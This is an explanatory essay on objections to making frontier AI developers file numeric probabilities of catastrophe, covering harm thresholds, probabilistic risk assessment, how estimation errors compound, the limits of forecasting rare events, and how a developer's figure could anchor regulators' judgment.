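# Objections to requiring numeric estimates of AI catastrophe from developers

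## What a required risk estimate would contain

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some researchers and campaigners want these companies to give regulators a numeric estimate of how likely their systems are to cause a catastrophe. A numeric mandate would make this a legal duty. European and American rules so far rely mostly on written safety policies, tests and incident reports. Critics of a numeric mandate doubt that anyone can produce a trustworthy figure, and several think that demanding one would itself cause harm.

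A risk estimate states how likely a defined harm is over a defined period and under defined conditions. In an invented example filing, a developer tells a regulator that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its system causes an incident killing more than 50 people. Changing the definition of the harm, period or conditions can change that number a lot, even if the system stays the same.

### What the number depends on

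Lawmakers and companies set different thresholds for a catastrophe. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found that xAI's threshold was more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm started at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Any incident that kills thousands also kills more than 50, so a developer estimating the probability of a mass-casualty event could never file a higher number under OpenAI's threshold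 than under the bill's, and would usually file a much lower one.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that where deaths are concerned, regulators in other industries more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single threshold. They can plot these pairs as a curve, with the number of deaths on one axis and the frequency on the other. The example filing gives only one point on that curve, so a reader cannot tell whether the same system has a 1 in 2,000 or a 1 in 2 million chance of killing 50,000 people.

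The estimate also depends on what "causes" means. The House bill requires only that the developer's work on a model "materially contribute" to the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) puts defining a system's boundaries before any risk analysis. A developer that counts only its own chatbot is estimating a different risk from one that counts every product running on its model. The paper also describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompting, connected tools and the products that other firms build on top.

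A developer has to state the period its estimate covers, because risk accumulates over time. A chance of 1 in 1,000 per year comes to just under 1 in 100 over ten years, if the yearly chance holds steady and the years are independent. If five developers each had that yearly risk, independently of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 200 per year. The developer also has to say whether its figure covers one model or everything it runs, including models that only its own staff use.

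Safeguards enter through the method of calculation. Probabilistic risk assessment means estimating the chance of an accident by breaking it into steps, giving each step a probability and combining them. Suppose the developer behind the example filing considers one route to disaster, with these invented inputs for a single year:

- a 20% chance that a capable group tries to build a biological weapon with the system's help
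- a 10% chance that the group gets past the safeguards, given that it tries
- a 10% chance that it then produces a working weapon
- a 50% chance that an attack with the weapon kills more than 50 people

Multiplying the four inputs (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) gives 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If the safeguards stopped only half of the attempts, the second input would be 0.5 and the result 1 in 200. A full assessment would add up the risk from many such routes. It would also have to state which safeguards it takes for granted, since assuming that nobody steals the model, for example, would change the estimate.

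The same calculation shows the gap between total and marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. If the group in the example would have had a 6% chance of producing a working weapon from textbooks and search engines alone, the system accounts for only the remaining four percentage points, and the marginal risk is 4 in 10,000 per year. The estimate therefore depends on the baseline. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic policies that let each company judge its safeguards relative to competitors' practices. Anthropic's reasoning was that if a rival had already built an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, its own contribution to the risk would be small. If every developer used that baseline, each could report a small marginal risk while the total risk kept growing. The US House of Representatives bill partly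 prevents this. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but rivals' foundation models, which are general-purpose models, don't count as other sources.

Finally, the developer can file a single value or a range. Koessler and colleagues distinguish quantitative estimates (a probability), semi-quantitative ones (a band such as 1–5%) and qualitative ones (a word such as "likely"). A single value leaves out the spread around it and doesn't show whether it is a median or a mean. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the true figure lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve centered on 1 in 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. The median is then 1 in 1,000, but the mean is about 2.7 in 1,000, because the high values raise the average more than the low values lower it. Both are defensible summaries of the same belief, so a developer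 that files one number has to say which it is.

### Thresholds and safety cases

A risk estimate is useful to a regulator mainly when it can be compared with a risk threshold, which is a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Many older industries have such thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million. Many industries with two such limits require operators whose risk falls between them to reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

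Whether the AI system in the example filing looks riskier than aircraft depends on the unit of exposure, so the comparison with these figures is easy to get wrong. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 in 1,000 per year is roughly 1 in 9 million per hour, more than a hundred times the aviation limit. But that limit applies to every hour that every aircraft flies. A hypothetical fleet flying 50 million hours a year exactly at the limit would have one such failure every twenty years on average, which is fifty times the yearly rate in the example filing.

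AI developers mostly use a different kind of limit, called a capability threshold. This is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards are required, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Ability is easier to test than risk, which also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well prepared society is. To combine the two kinds of threshold, a company or regulator can first decide what probability of harm is tolerable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and then find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies do this and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds while risk estimates remain unreliable.

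A safety case sets out step by step why people should believe that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A developer might argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A safety case may include probabilities, but many would consist almost entirely of test results and reasoning.

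### Three uses of a filed number

How a regulator uses the estimate in the example filing matters as much as how the developer arrived at it. The regulator could publish the number (disclosure use), weigh it among other evidence such as test results and incident reports (advisory use), or use it as the deciding factor in whether a system may proceed (trigger use), for example by blocking any system whose estimated risk is above 1 in 10,000 per year.

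The objections to numeric mandates apply more strongly to some of these uses than to others. A tenfold error is awkward in a published table, but it can decide the outcome under a trigger. A trigger also gives a developer the strongest reason to understate the risk, since a slightly lower figure may allow a product launch. Anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence later judgments, is mainly a problem for advisory use, where officials still have a judgment to make. The fear that a stated risk will come to look accepted applies most to publication, but a trigger set above zero raises it too, because the regulator has then announced a level of catastrophic risk that it will allow. A successful case against triggers therefore does not rule out disclosure, and Koessler and colleagues themselves favour thresholds that inform decisions without determining them.

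### Who wants numbers, and why

The best-known call for such an estimate came in 2025 from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He modeled it on a calculation from the Manhattan Project. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that the physicist Arthur Compton approved the first nuclear test after putting the chance of a runaway explosion in the atmosphere at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark says companies building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, have to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of it. He and three students calculated a probability of about 90% for a highly advanced system. He also hopes that several companies using one agreed method would create political pressure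 for safety measures. As PC Gamer reports it, the Compton constant specifies the harm but not the time period, safeguards or baseline, so a regulator could not yet compare two companies' answers.

Other advocates want the number so that developers can be held accountable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, has asked laboratories to quantify their beliefs. The most detailed case comes from SaferAI, the organisation that scored the twelve developers' policies. Stelling and colleagues argue that each company should state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. They reason that a company that declines to do this still sets a tolerance through its choice of safeguards, but one that outsiders have trouble examining. A written tolerance also lets outsiders see whether the company later loosens it.

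None of the twelve companies had a numeric risk tolerance. OpenAI put figures on severe harm but did not say what probability of it would be tolerable. Meta earned partial credit for hoping that its policy would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. Cohere rated the likelihood of harms in words, from low to very high, and NVIDIA had a formula multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, apparently without applying it to any particular scenario. No company published probability scores for its models of how harm might occur, so the estimate that a numeric mandate would require was missing too. SaferAI's overall grades, which ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, should be read with some caution, because the 65 criteria adapt a standard that one of the study's authors helped to write. The absence of numbers does not depend on the grading, but it is a finding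 about published documents, and companies may hold estimates they have not released.

### What the law requires now

The European Union's most detailed guidance is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of serious harms, but the estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a developer can describe a harm as "unlikely" without giving a number.

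California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the law's main duties: the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of risks from using their models internally. Developers choose their own thresholds and how to express the results. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

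Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the pending bills don't require a number either. The US House of Representatives bill comes closest, defining risk as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. That comparison involves probabilities, but the provisions on frameworks, transparency reports and outside verification don't require anyone to write one down. Developers would publish their assessments and the results, and licensed outside organisations would judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill; the changes they list concern state law, incident reporting and AI systems that help build their successors.

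The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the government estimate the risks. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems and collect data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents". Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

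According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a draft bill circulated by Anthropic would let the government ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. This test sets numbers for severity but describes likelihood only in words. The House bill does the same, requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material". One official could read the required likelihood as 1 in 50 and another as 1 in 50,000.

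### The objections and the general replies

Critics make five objections to requiring numeric estimates. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough, so a figure such as 1 in 1,000 would be falsely precise. A regulator who sees the developer's number first will judge everything afterwards against it. Stating a catastrophic risk in an official document may make it look like a risk that society has accepted. Work on the figure would crowd out the reasoned arguments and evidence that make up a safety case. And developers would pick the definitions and assumptions that produce a low number.

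Advocates of a mandate answer each of the five objections separately and also make two replies that apply to all of them. The first is that a company that deploys a system has already acted as though the risk were low enough, so a mandate only requires it to say how low. The second is that outsiders can challenge each input to a stated number, which they cannot do with an assurance that the risk is acceptable.

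## Whether the probability can be estimated

A developer could file an estimate of 1 in 1,000 per year with almost no evidence behind it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that for the worst outcome, human extinction, nobody can produce an estimate with much better support. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by citing past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking for trust in the forecaster's judgment, and that none of these works for extinction caused by AI. They reissued the essay in October 2026 and wrote in a new preface that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

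### Past cases, theory and judgment

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases from which an analyst infers a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different class might shift the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

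Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin global farming. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The risk from AI also depends on future inventions and government decisions, which nobody has equations for.

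The remaining way to estimate the probability is by judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds. These forecasts are now four years old, but other surveys have also found wide disagreement. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows one in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. One outlier can set either end of such a range, so the tournament's quartiles measure disagreement better.

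The wording of the question can matter even more than the choice of expert. In another study that titotal quotes, the institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2%. When the researchers listed some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. At least one of these medians must be wrong by a factor of hundreds. The respondents were members of the public who had probably never thought about the question in numbers, and wording may affect experts' answers less.

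Narayanan and Kapoor show why a regulator cannot use forecasters' past results to decide whom to trust on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth, and the other otherwise does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ on only about 1 event in 100, and then by at most one percentage point. If the floor is *e* (here 0.01), the gap between their average scores is on the order of *e*² under the logarithmic scoring rule and *e*³ under the Brier scoring rule. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. Telling the two forecasters apart would therefore take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

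Developers' filings would raise the same problem. If the true risk were 1 in 100 per year, ten times the figure in the example filing, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be 90%. If the filing were accurate, the chance would be 99%, so ten years without a catastrophe would barely favor one figure over the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using forecasts of extinction from AI to set government policy. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private decisions, and they encourage forecasts of AI's performance on tests and its economic effects. In the 2026 preface they add that Narayanan advises a forecasting panel run by the same institute. Their objection is partly political, because they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation and that a forecaster's hunch isn't an adequate one.

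The example filing concerns an incident that kills more than 50 people, which is far less severe than extinction. How much of the argument still applies depends on the evidence available for smaller catastrophes.

### What years without a catastrophe can show

A developer's catastrophe-free record is too short to support an estimate of 1 in 1,000 per year. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*), where e is about 2.718. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs a record long enough that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Solving e^(−0.001*n*) = 0.05 gives *n* of about 3,000, which could be 3,000 years from one system or a year from each of 3,000 comparable systems. Five developers with three catastrophe-free years each have 15 system-years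 in total, which rules out only rates above one catastrophe every five years.

Software engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, then sees it run without failure for a time *t*₀, should give it a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving a further time *t*. The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. By this formula, a developer needs 999 system-years without an incident before the predicted chance of one in the next year falls to 1 in 1,000. That is a best guess; a 95% bound would take about 3,000 system-years, and both are out of reach. An observer can reach high confidence sooner only by starting with a strong belief that the system is safe, and Littlewood and Strigini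 insist that such a belief needs its own scientific basis.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated test times for flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and an estimate based on one failure would still have very large statistical errors. They called failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour "ultrareliability". The example filing's rate, roughly 1 in 9 million per hour, is just outside that range. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly ever demonstrate reliability this high.

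AI developers are in a worse position than those engineers because they keep changing the system. Adding up years of experience makes sense only for similar systems, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They also warned that a program's reliability varies with its users and surroundings, and that fixing one fault can introduce another. A new AI model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked, and if it does, the predecessor's clean record is weak evidence that the new model is safe.

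Butler and Finelli found an exception for programs that rarely receive an input in normal use but that engineers can test quickly. Two weeks of testing could in theory cover a program that receives one input a month. Some steps on the way to an AI catastrophe are also quick to test. To show with 95% confidence that attackers get past a model's safeguards less than 10% of the time, a developer needs 29 independent attempts without a success, as long as its testers are as skilled and persistent as real attackers. Probabilistic risk assessment is appealing because it replaces one quantity that nobody can observe with several, some of which people can measure. But it multiplies these quantities together, so their errors multiply too.

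### How errors multiply

Suppose the developer behind the example filing breaks one route to disaster into five steps and gives each a 1 in 4 chance. The product is 1 in 1,024, close to the filed figure. Suppose also that each input is accurate only to within a factor of three, so its true value could be anywhere from 1 in 12 to 3 in 4. If all five inputs are three times too low, the true risk is 243 times higher (3⁵), or about 24% per year. If they are all three times too high, it is about 1 in 250,000.

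Independent errors would rarely line up like this, and some would cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The product is uncertain by a factor of 3 to the power of √5, or about 12, and the range narrows to between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 88. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 70.

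The choice between 12 and 243 therefore depends on whether the errors are related, and in AI they probably are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, reports that most current risk models assume independent inputs and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware escape detection, so an analyst who underestimates it at one step will tend to underestimate it at the others. Correcting for this is laborious because someone has to guess the correlation between each pair of inputs. Five inputs form ten pairs, and ten inputs form 45.

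Analysts can also go wrong by treating the steps as independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming a 50% chance at each of a series of stages. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking that a candidate who survives the early stages has better odds in the later ones. A developer can avoid this mistake by estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, but it then needs evidence about situations that may never have occurred.

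### When the analysis itself is wrong

These ranges take it for granted that the developer has multiplied the right things together. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability has to cover both possibilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if unsound) × P(unsound)

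Suppose there is a 5% chance that the analysis in the example filing is unsound, perhaps because it missed a way a catastrophe could happen, and that the yearly risk in that case is 5%. The formula gives 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345, about 3.5 times the filed figure. Most of this comes from the second term, which is 1 in 400 regardless of the figure the developer files. On the same assumptions, a filed estimate of one in a million would be too low by a factor of about 2,500.

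Allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate that is close to zero, because the true probability could be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

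A 5% chance of a serious flaw is not far-fetched. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found mistakes, mainly in rounding and transcription, in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. AI risk models are newer than either literature and have had fewer readers.

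The assumed 5% risk in the unsound case is harder to defend. titotal describes how people who know nothing about a subject name a figure like 5% out of modesty. For a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, that figure would be hundreds of times higher than the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. If the risk in the unsound case were 1% instead of 5%, the corrected figure would be only about 1.5 times the filed one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. The correction is therefore a guess, even if a model produced the original figure.

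A second analysis helps if it is independent of the first. If each had a 5% chance of being unsound, both would be unsound 1 time in 400. The second term would then shrink from 1 in 400 to 1 in 8,000. Analyses that relied on the same tests, experts and list of scenarios would reduce that term much less.

### What current risk models achieve

The most developed quantitative work so far covers cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of attack. The researchers, from SaferAI, which graded the developers' safety policies, broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. They then estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

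In the method Jackson and colleagues describe, historical data supply the level of risk without AI. Experts then judge how a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill, would change each input. The researchers also ask language models to make these judgments in the role of experts. They fit a curve to the answers for each probability and combine the curves by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from every curve and calculates the result. This gives a range for the expected damage per year. In the risk models, AI helps attackers across the different types of attack by giving them new abilities, speeding up their work or enabling less skilled people to attack, depending on the case.

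Nobody has been able to check whether these numbers are right. An insurer can compare a flood risk model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and Jackson and colleagues found that near misses were poorly documented. Even ordinary cyberattacks are hard to check the models against, because sources give different figures for the damage and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI was involved. The data may get worse as AI becomes a normal part of hacking, because researchers will have fewer attacks without AI to use as a baseline.

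The workshop also found that experts have to supply many of the inputs, because existing tests show whether a model has an ability but provide little evidence of how likely anyone is to use it or what would follow. It further found that each risk model covers only the scenarios its builders selected, so the total is better read as a minimum. A minimum can still show which safeguard would reduce the risk most, but it is a poor basis for trigger use, which requires a regulator to know that the risk is no higher than the limit.

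Jackson and colleagues see ways to test parts of a risk model. Researchers can vary an input to see how much the result moves, and a weak estimate matters less where the result hardly changes. They can check one step of the calculation by running trials that compare novices with and without an AI model's help. Several groups can also model the same risk separately. Even if their totals are far apart, their rankings of the possible safeguards may agree, and that agreement is useful. Adding detail to a single model is less promising, because dividing it into many steps with little data can make the result look more accurate than it is. Several of the coauthors build such models themselves, three of them at SaferAI, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses.

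### Ranges and bands

One answer to the charge of false precision is for developers to file a range or choose from fixed bands, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". Workshop participants thought that combining several weak sources of evidence could produce estimates accurate to within an order of magnitude. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment that produces a band for each risk and a written record of the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

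How useful a range is depends on its width and on where the regulator's limit lies. If the errors are independent, the five-step estimate above becomes a range from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 88. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 can act on that range because all of it is above the limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, it falls inside the range, and the regulator needs a rule about which end to use. If the errors all go in the same direction, the range widens to between 1 in 250,000 and 24%, which includes almost any limit a regulator would consider.

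Giving a range instead of a single number answers the complaint that "1 in 1,000" sounds more exact than it is. It helps less if nobody knows even the order of magnitude, because a range that reflects that uncertainty may be too wide to guide a decision, although some theories of rational belief treat a wide range as the correct response to thin evidence. A range produced by a simulation is also likely to be too narrow, because it reflects doubts about the inputs but leaves out the chance that the model has the wrong structure.

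### Probabilities for events without precedent

Defenders of forecasting reply that people can reason usefully about events that have no clear reference class. Combatants have used nuclear weapons in only one war, yet governments still have to judge how likely a conflict is to turn nuclear. Words such as "negligible" are no safer than numbers, because readers interpret them very differently. Numbers also make changes of mind visible. If a developer raises its estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 after a serious cyberattack, a regulator can ask what the developer learned, but it might miss a shift from "unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely".

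Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people may put probabilities on unique events, but they argue that the probabilities given for AI extinction have no solid basis. The benefits defenders list are real, but they come from recording a number and revising it publicly, which doesn't require the number to be accurate. These benefits support disclosing the estimate or using it as advice much better than they support using it as a trigger.

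*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) extends the argument with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against launching had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that risk managers routinely work with imprecise, disputed probabilities from expert opinion, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is also an option. This is a good argument for making some judgment of likelihood, but it doesn't show that a company should have to state that judgment as a number. An engineer's warning in words can be enough to stop a launch if managers listen.

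The unreliability of estimates also undermines confident claims that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that governments should prefer policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked how they could know that restrictions would probably increase the risk, and whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high. A developer that calls its risk "acceptable" under the European code is also making a claim about likelihood, which it can't support if nobody can estimate that likelihood.

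The two researchers are harder on high estimates, setting aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk, because campaigners use high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom. They think whoever wants the restriction should carry the burden of proof. Under a numeric mandate, developers would usually be filing low estimates to support systems that expose other people to danger, so by similar reasoning the developers should carry the burden of justifying those estimates.

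### Which harms are hardest to estimate

The objection is weakest for financial damage from cyberattacks. Analysts have records of past attacks that involved little AI, a shared catalogue of attack techniques, and tests of the relevant skills. Their estimates may still be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but new evidence can improve them.

Past terrorism gives analysts a baseline for estimating the risk of deliberate attacks that kill more than 50 people. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist incidents over 50 years, in which death tolls followed a regular pattern across three orders of magnitude. An attack with 50 deaths falls well inside that pattern, so an analyst can estimate how often such attacks happen without AI, and then has to judge how much AI adds. Extending the pattern to the death of all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism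 over 50 years. titotal warns against taking this number seriously, because it extends the trend by another seven orders of magnitude, and a very slight bend in the trend could lower the estimate a thousandfold. Biological attacks are harder to estimate than bombings. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK exists for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although trials with novices can test some of the steps.

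The objection is strongest for loss of control over an AI system and for extinction, because analysts can't be sure they have listed all the ways these could happen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast this with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will harm the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, many of the possible harms have never happened. No one has even thought of some of them, so an estimate that adds up the known scenarios leaves them out.

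Carpenter and colleagues propose to reduce the number of unimagined harms by repeatedly having teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They point to a US government program that in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb spreading radioactive cesium over Atlanta. But the insurers did not have to estimate how likely such an attack was, which is the difficult part for a numeric mandate.

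The example filing combines all these harms in one number, so the least certain estimate can account for most of the uncertainty in the total. Suppose the developer can show that AI-assisted cyberattacks contribute 2 in 10,000 per year to the risk, give or take a factor of three, but can say only that loss of control contributes between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The total could then be from about 1 in 15,000 to just over 1 in 100, and better evidence on cyberattacks would barely lower the upper end. If the mandate required a separate estimate for each type of harm, a regulator could at least use the cyberattack figure.

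## How a developer's number affects regulators' judgment

Experiments on anchoring suggest that a regulator that distrusts the figure in a filing will still find it hard to disregard. People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have just seen (the anchor), even if they know it is worthless.

In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

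Many well-known findings in social psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, but anchoring has held up. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) notes that a 2014 replication project found anchoring effects two to three times as large as the original effects.

Psychologists disagree about why anchors affect judgment. People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, although *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they adjust in a single direction. The anchor may instead bring to mind information consistent with it, so that an official who reads "1 in 1,000" thinks first of the safeguards that work. Or people may take the number as a hint from someone who knows more than they do, which would often be sensible.

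### Judges and software developers

Courts are a closer parallel to regulation than a wheel of fortune, because an interested party proposes a number and a professional then decides on one. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether legal professionals could ignore a number they knew was random. According to *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read a shoplifting case in which the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation. They were told that the demand was randomly generated, but those who saw the higher demand still gave longer sentences.

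Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so the researchers had junior lawyers determine the sentencing demand themselves by rolling dice, which were secretly loaded to give three or nine. The result influenced the lawyers' sentences, although 79% of them called it irrelevant to their decision. In related experiments, experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their sentences.

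Software developers show the same effect when they estimate their own work. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, asked 410 professionals how many lines of code they had written per hour on their last project. Before answering, half of them had to say whether it was more than 1 line, and the other half whether it was fewer than 200. Among developers without any training in biases, the median answers were 10 and 100 lines an hour. (This comparison leaves out three countries whose averages were unusually high or low.)

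Other developers first attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on anchoring and similar errors. Their medians were 10 and 30, so the workshop reduced the effect but didn't remove it. They made their estimates immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, and the researchers had not assigned people to the workshop at random. A simple warning seems to do less. Shepperd and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a client's guess of two months strongly influenced developers' estimates, even though the client admitted having no experience with software. In another study, developers who had been swayed by a client's expectations either denied it or said the influence was slight.

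### How far the example filing could move a regulator

Suppose a regulator has studied a system and, without seeing the developer's figure, would put the risk at 1 in 40 per year. It then opens the example filing and reads 1 in 1,000. If it gives the two estimates equal weight on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the result is their geometric mean:

√(1/40 × 1/1,000) = 1/200

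The regulator's estimate has fallen to a fifth of what it was. If the law blocked any system with a risk above 1 in 100 per year, the regulator would have blocked this one before reading the filing but would approve it afterwards. An ordinary average of the two probabilities would give 1 in 77, so the regulator would still block the system.

Equal weight is an assumption, but results like those of Shepperd and colleagues make it plausible. Their anchors differed by a factor of 200, and the untrained software developers' medians differed by a factor of 10. On a logarithmic scale, this gives the anchor a weight of about 43%, which would move the regulator's estimate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 160. The medians after the workshop imply a weight of about 21%, which would move the estimate to 1 in 78. These figures only illustrate the possible size of the effect, because nobody knows whether officials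 judging catastrophes would behave like programmers recalling their output.

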